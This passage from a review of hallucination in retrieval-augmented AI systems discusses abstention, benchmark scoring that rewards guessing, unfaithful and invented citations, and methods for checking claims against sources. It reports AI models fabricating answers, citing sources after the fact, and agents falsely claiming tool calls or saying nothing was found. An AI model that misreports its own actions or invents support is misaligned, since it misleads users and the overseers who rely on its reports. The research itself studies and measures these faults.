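The number of unsupported answers a system gives depends on how often retrieval fails to supply the answer and how often the model then abstains. In the earlier clinic example, retrieval failed to supply the answer to 118 of 1,000 staff questions. A model that fabricated on 1.19% of such questions would give one or two unsupported answers, compared with about 30 at a rate of 25% and about 116 at 98.1%. These figures are rough because a failed search may still return a useful hint.

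A model's memory rarely contains the right answer to questions about private documents, such as contracts and medical records, so do Rosario and colleagues expect the habit of always answering to do more harm there. They did not test this. Roig's study of leases comes close to such a test, though it used different models. At the shortest length, 17 of its 35 models fabricated answers to more than a quarter of the trap questions.

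The products' logs give some idea of how they decide. CustomGPT.ai's product abstained 289 times on questions that the collection could answer, and in 258 of those cases its search had returned no citations. It may therefore have been reacting to an empty search more than judging the passages. Gemini's search attached text to virtually every request, and the product almost always answered. (OpenAI's product does not expose comparable data.)

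Wrong answers usually came with sources too. Excluding the canaries, 98% of CustomGPT.ai's wrong answers had citations, and all of Gemini's had retrieved text attached. A system that treats the presence of retrieved text as proof of grounding would have accepted nearly all of them.

All three researchers work for CustomGPT.ai. They disclose this and have published the logs, and their product came last of the three products on their main score. A bigger weakness is the small number of canaries. The researchers give a confidence interval of 9% to 29% for CustomGPT.ai's canary rate, which treats the 54 trials as independent, although they are 18 questions asked three times each. Counting 18 questions instead gives roughly 6% to 39%. That is still far below Gemini's rate, but it does not distinguish CustomGPT.ai's rate from OpenAI's, as the researchers acknowledge.

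The test also ran with reasoning off or at its lowest setting, and Google's product used a Flash model because of a daily limit on the larger Pro model. The results are therefore weak evidence of how the strongest models would do with reasoning on. Reasoning might not help, given how the thinking models did on Vectara's leaderboard, but that leaderboard tests summarising an article, which is a different task from noticing that an answer is missing.

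### Why guessing pays

Kalai and colleagues argue that models guess partly because benchmarks reward it. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer costs k points and an abstention scores 0. If the model's answer has probability p of being correct, the expected score from answering is

p − k(1 − p)

Answering is worth at least as much as abstaining when this is zero or more, which means

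p ≥ k/(k + 1)

If a benchmark gives one point for a correct answer, zero for abstaining and minus k for a wrong answer, guessing raises a model's expected score only when its chance of being right is above k/(k + 1). That threshold is 0.5 for k = 1, 0.8 for k = 4 and 0.9 for k = 9. Most benchmarks use k = 0, so even a guess with a one-in-a-thousand chance of being right raises the expected score. Developers who use such scores to choose between versions of a model will tend to choose the one that guesses.

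Do Rosario and colleagues scored their results with k = 4 and then tried other values. OpenAI's product came first every time. Gemini's was second at k = 1 and k = 4 but last at k = 9, where wrong answers were penalised most. CustomGPT.ai's answered the fewest canaries but was last at k = 4 because it received no points for the many answerable questions it declined. The products were not given the scoring rule, so the scores reflect their normal behaviour, not their ability to follow a stated threshold.

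Some benchmarks already penalise errors. One is AA-Omniscience, run by Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. It rewards correct answers, penalises hallucinations and does not penalise refusals. In March 2026 Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview led with a score of 33 on a scale from −100 to 100, although it answered 55% of the questions correctly. AA-Omniscience tests what models know without documents, so it does not measure how they behave when a supplied document lacks the answer.

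A penalty for errors helps only if the model can accurately estimate its chance of being right. Suppose a model estimates that chance at 90% on a set of questions where it is actually right 60% of the time. If a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong answer loses 4, the model will answer every question and average 0.6 − 4 × 0.4 = −1 point per question, when it could have scored 0 by abstaining.

A more basic problem for records is that p is the probability that an answer is true, not that the documents support it. Suppose 85% of a clinic's patients do not smoke. A scribe that invents "non-smoker" for every patient whom nobody asked is above the 0.8 threshold and earns an average of 0.85 − 4 × 0.15 = 0.25 points per note.

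To avoid this, do Rosario and colleagues deduct k points for any answer to a canary, even a true one. For a record, p should likewise be the probability that the source supports the claim. If nobody asked about smoking and the patient's earlier notes contain nothing about it, that probability is zero for the claim that the patient doesn't smoke, even if most patients don't.

### Whether fabrication is inevitable

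The theory of Kalai and colleagues sets a minimum error rate for models whose probabilities are well calibrated. It sets no useful minimum for a model that may abstain. Take a model that outputs "I don't know" to everything. It makes no errors, so err = 0. As a classifier, it gives every factual statement a probability near zero and rejects them all, including the valid half of the mixture, which makes err_iiv about 1/2. Their inequality, err ≥ 2 · err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ, then becomes

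0 ≥ 1 − |V|/|E| − δ

When plausible errors far outnumber valid statements, this can hold only if δ is close to 1, which means the model's probabilities are badly calibrated against the training text, where people rarely answer everything with "I don't know". The theorem allows this miscalibration, so a model that may abstain is not mathematically bound to fabricate. However, the theorem does not show how to build a useful model that avoids fabrication.

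Their argument about benchmarks proves mathematically that guessing gives the best expected score when wrong answers are not penalized. It does not prove that current models guess for this reason. Whether they do depends on how developers train and select them. The large differences between models in Roig's study are compatible with this explanation but do not test it, because the study did not vary the training. One could test it directly by training two copies of a model under different scoring rules and comparing how often each fabricates.

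The theory also applies less directly to answers missing from documents than to the birthdays in its best-known example. A model cannot work out a birthday it never saw, but an ordinary text search of the leases in its context would show whether a landlord appears in them. The model therefore has all the information it needs to correctly decline trap questions of that sort. Even so, the best-case fabrication rates in Roig's study ranged from 1% to 78% at the shortest length.

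Abstention can withhold answers that the collection contains. CustomGPT.ai abstained unnecessarily in 289 trials, about 10% of those in which the collection contained the answer, and still answered in 9 of the 54 trials in which it did not. A stricter rule for answering would probably reduce the number of these unsupported answers but increase the number of unnecessary abstentions. To reduce both, a system has to get better at telling whether a passage supports an answer.

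## Whether a citation shows where a claim came from

Citations let readers check an answer, but they do not guarantee that the answer came from the cited source, or even that the source supports it. In the test of commercial RAG products described above, nearly all the wrong answers from two of the three products included citations.

### Four ways a citation can fail

Suppose the clinic's assistant writes that a cough lasting three weeks calls for a chest X-ray, and links to a guideline. If the model invented the guideline, a reader who follows the link will discover this at once.

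A real guideline may also fail to support the claim. It might cover coughs in children, or discuss X-rays without giving a three-week limit. The reader has to check the guideline itself to notice the problem.

Sometimes the source supports only part of the claim. If the note contains "ibuprofen 400 mg three times daily" and cites the patient's words "some ibuprofen for a few days", the citation supports only the drug, but the reader sees a single link for the whole sentence.

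A source may support a claim even though the model did not use it. In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) give the example of a model that is asked "What is the capital of Germany?" and given a document containing the answer. The model may write "Berlin" from what it learned in training, then cite the document because the document agrees. They call this kind of unfaithful citation post-rationalization. The output would be the same if the model had taken the answer from the document.

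Some systems search for citations only after writing the answer, so their citations don't show where the claims came from. Other systems have the model write each citation along with its sentence, but nothing in the procedure makes the model rely on the passage it cites.

### Citation precision and recall

Researchers usually score citations with two measures. Citation recall is the share of claims that their cited passages support, counting only claims that need a citation. Citation precision is the share of citations that support the claim they accompany. Take a short note with three claims and four citations:

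| Claim | Citations | Content of the cited passages |
|---|---|---|
| Cough for three weeks | [1], [2] | The transcript and the patient's booking form both give three weeks |
| Took ibuprofen 400 mg | [3], [4] | [3] mentions "some ibuprofen"; [4] is an unrelated X-ray report |
| No known allergies | none | – |

Only the claim about the cough has full support, so recall is 1/3, or 33%. Citations [1] and [2] support their claim, which makes precision 2/4, or 50%. If partial support counts, [3] also passes and precision rises to 75%.

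Published citation scores depend on the scoring rules. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026), a method for training research agents, uses a lenient rule for precision, passing a citation if the cited passage supports some key points of the statement. For recall, an uncited claim scores zero if the judging model labels the claim as needing a citation.

A system can raise its precision by citing less. Without [3] and [4], the note's precision would be 100% and its recall would still be 33%. Neither score measures faithfulness, because both would be the same if the model had guessed "three weeks" and found the two passages afterwards.

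### Invented sources

Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, checked the web addresses that ten commercial systems had cited in answers to research questions. The systems included GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which newer models have since replaced. If a page did not load, they looked for it in the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages. An archived copy meant the page had existed but gone offline. If there was no copy, they counted the address as invented.

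By this count, the systems invented 3.0% to 13.3% of their addresses. Rao and colleagues consider these rates conservative, partly because they did not count pages that blocked their program. But the rates could also be too high, because the archive lacks many real pages, and any of those that went offline would count as invented.

They also report that "deep research" agents, which search many times and write long reports, invented 10.7% of their addresses, compared with 4.8% for models that search once. This comparison depends heavily on Google's agent, one of only two in the study, which supplied 73% of the agents' addresses and invented 13.3% of its own. OpenAI's agent invented 3.5%, a lower rate than six of the eight simpler systems.

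Invented addresses are fairly easy to catch, because a program can test whether a page loads. Rao and colleagues gave three models a tool that does this and let them correct their own citations. The share of dead addresses, which had ranged from 4.9% to 16.0%, fell below 1%. In another count in the same paper, invented addresses alone made up 1.8% for GPT-5.1. A smaller model, GPT-5 nano, called the tool but kept proposing addresses the tool had flagged. The tool also could not classify 10% to 20% of addresses, often because of paywalls or sites that block automated requests.

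Invented web addresses seem to be rare in more recent everyday use. In *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*, Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026) collected 171,264 conversations that 613 people had donated from their use of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek. Only 1% to 2% of the web addresses the assistants cited were invented.

References to papers and books have been less reliable. In *Influence of Topic Familiarity and Prompt Specificity on Citation Fabrication*, GPT-4o wrote six literature reviews on mental health and invented 35 of their 176 references. The share ranged from 1 of 35 in a general review of major depression to 11 of 24 in a specialised review of binge eating disorder. In *Evaluating the Citation Accuracy of ChatGPT-5*, the model invented 195 of 2,736 references (7.1%) on orthopaedic guidelines, and only 49% were correct in every detail. The most common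 error was a wrong PubMed number (a paper's identifier in a large medical database). A wrong number may well belong to another real paper, so a program that checks only whether the number exists would accept it.

### Real sources that do not support the claim

Search largely stopped models from inventing web addresses early on, but it did not ensure that the pages supported the claims. *How well do LLMs cite relevant medical references?* (2024), a preprint on medical answers, reports that models without web access gave valid addresses only 40% to 70% of the time. GPT-4 with search did not invent addresses, yet nearly half of its answers contained at least one statement that its references did not support. An automated pipeline called SourceCheckup generated the questions and did the scoring, which agreed with the consensus of three doctors 88% of the time.

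*An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) evaluates seven models on 800 questions. Between 50% and 90% of the answers were not fully supported by the sources they cited. For GPT-4o with web search, about 30% of individual statements were unsupported, and nearly half of the answers were not fully supported.

These two figures for GPT-4o suggest that unsupported statements cluster within certain answers. If each statement independently had a 30% chance of being unsupported, only 17% of answers with five statements would be fully supported (0.7⁵), but slightly more than half of GPT-4o's answers were fully supported. A reader who checks one citation therefore learns something about the rest of that answer but little about other answers.

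AI assistants have similar problems when they answer questions about the news. For *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, worked with 22 media organisations in 18 countries. Their journalists judged how ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity answered questions about the news. According to the press release (EBU, 2025), 45% of answers had at least one significant issue and 20% had major accuracy problems. Sourcing problems were the most common, and they were serious in 31% of answers.

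That 31% covers missing, misleading and incorrect attributions, so it does not separate invented sources from real ones that fail to support the claim. The rate also varied widely between products. The EBU and BBC report that 72% of answers from the 2025 version of Gemini had a significant sourcing issue, compared with under 25% for each of the other assistants tested that year.

The donated conversations are more recent and allow a closer look. Amani and colleagues split the assistants' answers into small claims and had language models compare each claim with the pages. The citation right after a claim supported it in 30% to 46% of cases. For some of the rest, the support was in another citation elsewhere in the answer. For ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, another 14% to 53% of claims had support only in pages that the search had returned but the assistant had not cited. At least 15% to 20% had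 no support in any of the pages. (These ranges include tests in which the researchers put the same questions to all the models. In a check by human annotators, the automated judgments were right 93% of the time.)

Unsupported claims were also less accurate. ChatGPT's claims averaged 3.47 out of 5 for factuality when the adjacent citation supported them and 2.84 when no page did.

Amani and colleagues worry that assistants use pages without crediting them. They may be right, but their method tests whether a page supports a claim, not whether the assistant used the page. ChatGPT's searches returned an average of about 43 web addresses per question, so a claim from the model's parametric memory could easily match something on one of those pages.

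### Lost citations and invented content

A research agent can score badly on recall without fabricating many claims. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) studies three open-source systems in which several language models work in stages. A "searcher" condenses web pages, a "researcher" writes notes from the results, and an "orchestrator" assembles the report. Claims and citations can change at every handover.

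The researchers traced each unsupported sentence back through these stages. At each one, they checked whether the text followed from the component's input, whether the supporting input had citations, and whether the component had passed those citations on. This let them distinguish invented content from content whose citations were lost or incomplete.

| | AI-Q | MS-Agent | TrajectoryKit |
|---|---|---|---|
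| Citation recall | 58.7% | 28.5% | 7.1% |
| Invented content, as a share of errors | 31% | 11% | 95% |
| Implied share of claims with invented content | 13% | 8% | 88% |

The last row is the share of claims that failed multiplied by the share of errors that were inventions. It is a rough estimate, because one sentence can contain several errors, the sample was 20 reports, and the automatic labels matched human ones on 76% of 50 test sentences. Even so, MS-Agent had apparently no more invented content than AI-Q, although its recall was half as high. Some MS-Agent reports cited the internal notes of an earlier stage instead of the sources, so readers have no source to check.

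In TrajectoryKit, the orchestrator repeatedly attached a precise, invented statistic to a real source that did not contain it. TrajectoryKit runs entirely on a small model, gpt-oss-20b. Hirsch and colleagues think this explains the difference between the systems better than TrajectoryKit's design does, but they did not test that explanation by running the systems on the same model.

Components that condensed a single document made few mistakes, while AI-Q's researcher, which combined several documents, made a mistake in 71% of sampled sentences. Hirsch and colleagues therefore gave AI-Q's orchestrator the original snippets instead of the researcher's notes. On 50 questions, precision rose from 87.6% to 94.1% and recall from 64.5% to 69.7%. The gain in recall may be due to chance, since each recall figure has a standard error of about 4 points. Precision alone can mislead, since before the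 change about seven in eight citations were relevant but more than a third of the claims lacked adequate support.

### Planting words to test whether a citation moves

None of these measurements can detect a correct citation to a source that the model did not use. Wallat and colleagues tested for such cases by adding a few words to a passage the model had not cited. They reasoned that if a model cites a passage because it took the answer from there, it should still cite that passage after the change.

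The researchers tested Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that Cohere trained to answer with citations. The model first answered questions using five Wikipedia passages. The researchers then copied a short phrase from each answer, usually two to four words, to the end of another passage and ran the model again. When they added the phrase to a random passage, the model cited that passage in 116 of 936 cases (12%). The rate was 57% for relevant passages that the model had not cited before, and 55% for passages it had cited for something else.

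In *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, Khan and Bhuyan (2026) repeated the test on a much smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. In one example, they asked it who plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight*. The model correctly answered Heath Ledger and cited a passage about him. They then added "Heath Ledger plays the" to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon and asked again. The model gave the same answer but cited the cartoon summary instead, even though the passage about Ledger was still available.

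They also added a control without planted words. A model might cite the altered passage for reasons that have nothing to do with the planting, so the effect of the planting is

effect = P(cites the passage | words planted) − P(cites the passage | no words planted)

The design of the researchers' main test makes the second term zero. They chose a passage that the model had not cited for the claim, and the model always generated the most likely token. Removing the planted words restores the original input, so the model produces the original citation again.

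The control matters more for passages that the model had already cited for a different sentence. If any citation to the altered passage counts, planting appears to work 79% to 90% of the time. But without planted words, the model cites those passages 100% of the time, because the researchers selected them for having a citation. (Wallat and colleagues describe counting citations for the planted phrase, so this does not necessarily undermine their 55%.)

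The table gives the results of the main test, where the planted passage was one the search had returned but the model had not cited for the claim. The first three question sets use Wikipedia, and RAGTruth uses other web pages.

| Citations that moved | Base model | Search-R1 | ReSearch | R-Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NQ | 14.0% | 12.8% | 14.1% | 14.7% |
| QAMPARI | 9.1% | 13.4% | 7.5% | 12.2% |
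| HAGRID | 14.8% | 13.8% | 13.6% | 18.6% |
| RAGTruth | 2.9% | 4.1% | 3.6% | 5.9% |

Other researchers trained the search agents Search-R1, ReSearch and R-Search from the same base model. During training, a program rewards the model when its final answer matches a reference. The reward does not depend on which passage the model cites, so there is no obvious reason for it to make citations more faithful.

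Khan and Bhuyan detected no improvement. The only statistically significant difference was on RAGTruth, where R-Search's rate was 3.0 points higher (worse) than the base model's. Their test had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 7 points, so smaller gains remain possible. On NQ, the confidence interval for Search-R1 extends to 6.9 points below the base model's rate, a reduction of about half. Their statement that this training teaches a model nothing about honest citation is therefore too strong.

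All four models also share one base model with 7 billion parameters, far smaller than the models behind most commercial products. Khan and Bhuyan gave every model the same five passages, but the three agents had learned to run their own searches and might cite differently when they choose what to read. The researchers also had to exclude questions that a model declined to answer, including 52% of the QAMPARI questions for Search-R1.

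The more basic limitation is that the test measures how sensitive citations are to surface wording, not what the model relied on. After researchers plant the words, the cartoon summary does contain "Heath Ledger plays the", so a model told to answer only from the passages might reasonably cite it. Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge this reading but did not check by hand how often it applies. The test can also miss unfaithful citations, because a model that answers "Berlin" from memory may keep citing the same document however many words researchers plant elsewhere.

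Another approach is to change the cited passage and see whether the answer changes. Wallat and colleagues propose this as a condition of faithfulness, but they did not test it. A changed answer would be good evidence that the model relied on the passage, but an unchanged one would be harder to interpret, because a model that already knows the answer might repeat it even if it had used the passage the first time.

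### How a model decides to cite

In *How Do LLMs Cite?*, van Dort and Heuss (2026) looked inside a model instead. They ran Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct twice on each question, once with a document that contained the answer, such as "Kampala is the capital of Uganda", and once with a document that contained an unrelated fact of the same form. They told the model to cite the document only if it had used it.

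They then copied activations, the network's intermediate numbers, from one run into the other, one part of the network at a time. After each change, they measured how much more likely the model was to continue with "[", which opens a citation, than with a full stop. If copying a part's activations from the first run into the second restores this difference, that part helps produce the citation.

Many parts of the model contributed to the decision. Disrupting one of them could remove more than 60% of the effect, but no single attention component could restore much of it. Much depended on whether a name in the question matched one in the document. Although the word "Uganda" in the question was the same in both runs, changing the activations at that word was enough to restore or break the citation. These activations apparently carry information about whether the document also mentions Uganda.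 The model's representation of the answer, "Kampala", was not among the strongest influences.

van Dort and Heuss conclude that citing relies heavily on shallow shortcuts and may run in parallel with answering. This would help to explain the Joker example, since the cartoon summary shares "Batman" and "Joker" with the question. But in their data, the document that named the right country was also the one with the answer, so matching names was a perfectly good way to decide whether to cite. A harder test would use a document that mentions Uganda but not its capital. The study also covers only one model and short factual questions, and it did not trace how the model produced its answers. It therefore cannot show how much the two processes overlap.

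### When a correct citation is enough

One could reply that faithfulness is unimportant because a reader who finds the claim in the cited passage has a good reason to believe it, whether or not the model processed the passage before generating the claim. People do something similar when they remember a fact and then look up a reference for it.

This is mostly right for a reader who checks every citation, but an unfaithful citation can still mislead that reader in one way. A system that looks for support after writing a claim will tend to pick passages that agree with it and may leave out ones that don't. Magesh and colleagues suspected this of the Westlaw tool, which seemed to have left out cases that its own database flagged as bad law.

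Few readers check everything. *When fluency outpaces provenance*, an article on health information, points out that users may lack the time, database access, language skills or expertise to check sources, and that checking becomes an extra task after the answer has arrived. It also notes that a real source can support a claim but still be inadequate, for example because it is out of date or describes a different kind of patient.

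For a stored record, citation correctness should come first, since the measurements above suggest that unsupported claims are common. A system can automatically compare a claim with its cited passage and store the exact supporting words alongside the claim. Neither step requires knowing how the model arrived at the claim.

Faithfulness matters when a source turns out to be wrong. Suppose a hospital letter lists a penicillin allergy by mistake, and the hospital has also told the patient she has one. She repeats this to her doctor at her next visit. The model writing the visit note takes the allergy from the letter but cites her words in the transcript. The citation is correct, since she did say it. But when the hospital corrects the letter, a search for notes that cite it will miss this one, and the false allergy will stay in her record.

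Until someone can measure faithfulness reliably, it is safer to store a list of every passage the model received, whether or not the model cited it. After the correction, the clinic could review all notes whose input included the letter. It would have to check many notes that never used the allergy, but it would find this one. The list would not help with a claim from the model's parametric memory, because no document in the clinic's files would be its source.

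## Checking claims against their sources

A verifier compares an answer with its sources, which few readers have time to do. Most work in four steps. They split the answer into claims, look for evidence on each one, label the claim as supported, contradicted or unsupported, and then keep, delete or rewrite it. Any step can introduce a mistake, and later steps rarely correct it.

### Splitting an answer into claims

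Verifiers split sentences into separate claims because a sentence can be partly right. If a statement with several parts is left whole, the verifier may accept all of it on evidence for only one part. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) reports this as a recurring error.

Splitting a sentence into claims can also separate a claim from words it needs. *CREDENCE* (2026) gives the example of a sentence that names Albert Einstein once and covers both his 1905 theory of special relativity and his Nobel Prize. Splitting it at "and" leaves "He received the Nobel Prize in Physics in 1921", which no longer identifies the winner, so a repair step puts the name back. Statements that are unclear on their own are also common in test data. For *Verifying the Verifiers*, Seo, Han and colleagues (2025) collected examples from 14 fact-checking benchmarks. They discarded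 about 42% of them, including "This is not considered overpopulation", because a language model judged the statements ambiguous or unverifiable by themselves.

A lost qualifier is harder to notice because the remaining claim still looks complete. Suppose the doctor tells the patient with the cough to start antibiotics if she gets a fever, and the note reads "To start antibiotics if she develops a fever." If the splitter drops the condition, it produces "The patient is to start antibiotics." The transcript doesn't support that claim, so the verifier flags the note's sentence even though it is correct.

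The same fault can hide a fabricated claim. Suppose the patient mentions that she had asthma as a child, and the note reads "Has had asthma, worse since last winter." If the splitter keeps only "The patient has had asthma", the verifier finds support and passes the sentence without checking "worse since last winter".

Some tools that split text into separate claims try to keep qualifiers and negations. *TriQua* (2026) instructs the model to attach qualifiers to the basic claim and to keep words such as "not" inside the verb phrase, where they are less likely to get lost. In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) instead check whole sentences in the context of the full report, and a sentence fails if any part of it is unsupported. This keeps the qualifiers but does not show which part is unsupported.

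Serious splitting errors may be fairly rare. *VetScore* (2026), which describes a system for checking veterinary answers, reports problems in 11 of 120 inspected pieces of text (9%), including five slight changes of meaning. Correcting the splits by hand barely changed the average score. Even so, dropping a single "if" during splitting can matter in a medical record.

The splitting rule also affects the measured error rate. If one sentence in a ten-sentence note contains an invented date, 10% of the sentences are faulty. Splitting each sentence into three claims lowers the rate for the same note to 3.3%. Belikova and Rykov (2026), in *Mycelium*, therefore warn against comparing claim-level scores that come from different splitting rules.

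### Finding the evidence

A verifier can read all of a short source for every claim, but it has to search a long one, and that search can fail in the same ways as the original retrieval. If the search returns the wrong passage, a supported claim looks unsupported.

In one example from *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Mulakkayala, van Stein and Plaat, 2026), the repair program looked for the source text that shared the most words with the claim "The ambiance is classy and casual, with upscale and trendy elements." It returned a sentence about a menu that was "too scattered and overwhelming".

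Even with the right passage, a verifier may need outside knowledge to judge a claim. In one of Seo and colleagues' examples, it will find support only if it can identify "Red Devils" and "United" as the same football club. Either verdict is defensible, because the document itself does not make that connection.

### Why a contradiction check is not enough

A check that looks only for contradictions passes every claim the source doesn't address, so a model can invent more undetected when the source covers less. If the patient said she took "some ibuprofen" and the note reads "ibuprofen 400 mg", the invented dose passes because nothing in the transcript contradicts it. The check also passes "lungs clear" when nobody mentioned the lungs.

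Fabricated details can outnumber contradictions. *K-FinHallu* (2026) reports on a Korean financial chatbot that answered real users from retrieved documents. Experts confirmed 224 hallucinations among the errors they examined in detail. Of these, 73 were fabricated details and only 45 (20%) were contradictions, so even a perfect check for contradictions would have missed the other 80%.

The stricter rule is to pass a claim only if the source supports it. This treats contradicted and unsupported claims alike, as many benchmarks do. Telling them apart still helps with repair, because a contradicted claim has a source sentence that could replace it, while an unsupported one often has none.

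Missing support is also harder to recognise. Demir and Canbaz (2026), in *When Citations Mislead?*, had a language model write 849 supported claims about 85 recent decisions of New York's highest court. The model then altered them to make false or unsupported ones, for a total of 3,396 claims. The false claims included swapped names, reversed outcomes and changed conditions, such as "admissible regardless of" in place of "admissible if". The unsupported claims included plausible details missing from the decision and precedents the court had not cited.

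Seven language models labelled the claims, each given the full decision. The best reached an accuracy of 0.97, but across the models missing support was harder to detect than contradiction, and the invented precedents caused the largest drop. One likely reason is that a single sentence can prove a contradiction, whereas a verifier has to read the whole decision to confirm that support is absent. The mix of claims probably raised the overall score, since half were contradictions and only a quarter were unsupported.

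### Kinds of verifier

An entailment model is a fairly small model trained to decide whether one text follows from another. MiniCheck, for example, has 7 billion parameters and was trained on about 35,000 labelled pairs. A model judge is a general-purpose language model prompted to do the same task. Judges cost more to run but need no special training.

Seo and colleagues compared MiniCheck with 12 general models on about 1,600 examples. They scored each with macro F1, which averages performance on supported and unsupported statements and runs from 0 to 100. MiniCheck scored 81.2, against 86.0 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 85.4 for OpenAI's o1. Adding nine worked examples to the prompt improved all but one of the general models and put o1 first. MiniCheck trailed o1 most on statements that required combining several facts. Newer models have replaced all of these, so the exact ranking matters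 less than the broader results.

In exact matching, a program takes a value from the answer, such as an amount or a date, and searches for it in the source without using a language model. *Zero Hallucination, by Construction* (Răduță, Velicu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a claim form whose total is €1,234.56. If the model writes €1,243.56, the figure looks reasonable, but the program doesn't find it in the source and flags it.

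Răduță and colleagues compared matching with model judges on 2,700 test answers from RAGTruth, a widely used collection in which human annotators marked unsupported text. They measured AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen faulty answer gets a worse score than a randomly chosen clean one, which is 0.5 for guessing. Claude Haiku 4.5 reached 0.846 and GPT-5.4-mini reached 0.843, but matching reached only 0.640, even when it allowed for near matches and arithmetic.

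The researchers work at FlowX.AI, whose product the paper describes, and they tested a simplified version of the product's matching method. On text written from structured records, matching was modestly better than guessing, with an AUROC of 0.667. The researchers overstate this result when they call matching a strong signal for such text. Its F1 was 0.776, but their published totals imply that about 64% of the answers were faulty, so a program that flagged every answer would have scored 0.78.

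Matching also cannot check a claim that contains no value. Li and Liu (2026), in *When Financial Fine-tuning Fails*, sort invented financial claims into three levels by how easily a program can detect them. "USD 1.3 billion" is easy to extract. "Growth of 11%" is a conventional phrase whose number needs checking against the source. "Maintained stable debt levels" describes a quantity without giving a number, so a verifier has to understand the sentence. A medical equivalent would be "symptoms well controlled".

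The last method, self-consistency, needs no source. The system runs the same question through the model several times and treats answers that vary as unreliable. This works when the model guesses at random among many possibilities, as with an unfamiliar birthday, but fails when it gives the same wrong answer every time.

*Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) calls this a self-consistent error. In its procedure, the model gives its most likely answer and then 15 randomly sampled answers. If all 16 mean the same thing and are wrong, the error is self-consistent, and comparing the samples cannot reveal it. The scribe that writes "none known" under "Allergies" when nobody has mentioned any could produce 16 matching notes. Agreement between samples shows that the model strongly favors one answer, which may come entirely from its training.

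### Miss rates by type of error

An overall miss rate can hide large differences between types of error. RAGTruth distinguishes "baseless" text, which the source does not support, from conflicts, which contradict the source. *LettuceDetect* (2025) shows a conflict in which the source has "lowest 75% or highest 25%" and the answer has "highest 75%".

The method in *Hallucination Span Detection with Input-Side Evidence Alignment* (2026) looks for the part of the input that corresponds to each part of the output. It missed about 24% of the obvious text with no basis in the input and 17% of the subtle kind, but it missed 84% of the obvious text that conflicted with the input and 82% of the subtle kind. Demir and Canbaz found the opposite pattern with model judges. The method probably misses more conflicts because a distortion such as "highest 75%" closely resembles the original phrase in the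 source and so looks like a good match, while an invented detail resembles nothing there.

Software agents sometimes make false claims about their own actions, such as reporting a search they never ran. *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2026) presents NabaOS, which records each tool call and its results in a "receipt" and checks the agent's statements against these receipts. The table converts the published detection rates into miss rates.

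| Type of error | Self-consistency | Text patterns | NabaOS receipts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented tool call | 62% | 80% | 5.8% |
| Wrong count | 48% | 55% | 12.4% |
| Wrong fact | 59% | 70% | 10.9% |
| Inference presented as fact | 45% | 85% | 17.7% |
| False report that nothing was found | 65% | 75% | 8.7% |
| Invented source | 52% | 88% | 21.6% |

The receipts work best when a claim can be checked with a simple lookup. For example, if a receipt lists three results, the statement "I found nothing" is false. Inferences are harder to check, partly because the system relies on the model to label them as inferences. These figures come from the developers' tests of their own system, so an independent test might find higher miss rates.

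No claim-by-claim check can detect an omission, because there is no claim to check. People find omissions difficult too. In an experiment with 800 participants, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, showed people a model's reasoning about moral scenarios. Participants reported an error in 66.3% of cases with an invented detail and 39.4% of cases with a missing step. (They also reported one in 15.5% of cases with no planted error.)

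### Disputed benchmark labels

Researchers calculate miss rates and false alarm rates from human labels, which are often wrong or debatable. Seo and colleagues had several models check 1,749 examples, then inspected 344 where a model disagreed with the official label and gave a convincing explanation. They judged the label wrong in 117 of these, the example ambiguous in 159, and the model wrong in only 68.

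After the researchers corrected the labels and removed the ambiguous examples, every verifier whose rankings they compared scored higher, and MiniCheck fell from second place to fifth. But they had checked only the examples where a model's answer differed from the label, so they did not look for mistakes that the models and an annotator had both made. The corrections were therefore likely to favour the models.

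In *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?*, Atasoy, Mutlu and colleagues (2026) reached a similar result with GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. When both models disagreed with the label on a summary, two of the researchers adjudicated. They sided with the models in 15 of 21 cases from one benchmark and 55 of 63 from another. They could read the models' explanations before deciding, and if they could not agree, the models' own verdicts counted as votes. The original labels were probably unreliable, but this procedure probably exaggerates how unreliable they were.

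Experts also make many mistakes when they work alone. Huang and colleagues recruited PhD-level specialists to check research reports on questions from their own fields, and hid claims with known answers among those to be checked. The specialists labelled only 60.8% of these hidden claims correctly. After four rounds of reviewing verdicts and evidence from increasingly capable models, they labelled 90.9% correctly. Seeing the claims again may explain some of the improvement. Their task was harder than comparing a note with a transcript because they had to consider the wider scientific literature.

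People also don't always agree on what counts as an error. In *Detecting Hallucinations in Authentic LLM-Human Interactions*, Ren, Gruhlke and Lauscher (2025) had three trained annotators label the same 200 real conversations. The annotators' agreement was 0.591 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

Label errors affect the false alarm rate most. *Retromorphic Testing with Hierarchical Verification for Hallucination Detection in RAG* (2026) examines a relabelled version of RAGTruth, in which 676 answers that the original annotators left unmarked contain at least one hallucination. Many of the newly marked hallucinations were unsupported generalisations or tentative inferences stated as fact. Flagging one of these counts as a false alarm under the old labels but as a correct detection under the new ones.

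Excessive flagging is still a problem. *LEMON* (2026) examined a sample of the labels that a Qwen model had given to RAGTruth-style answers. The model's most common mistake was flagging supported text, and clear misses of unsupported text were rare.

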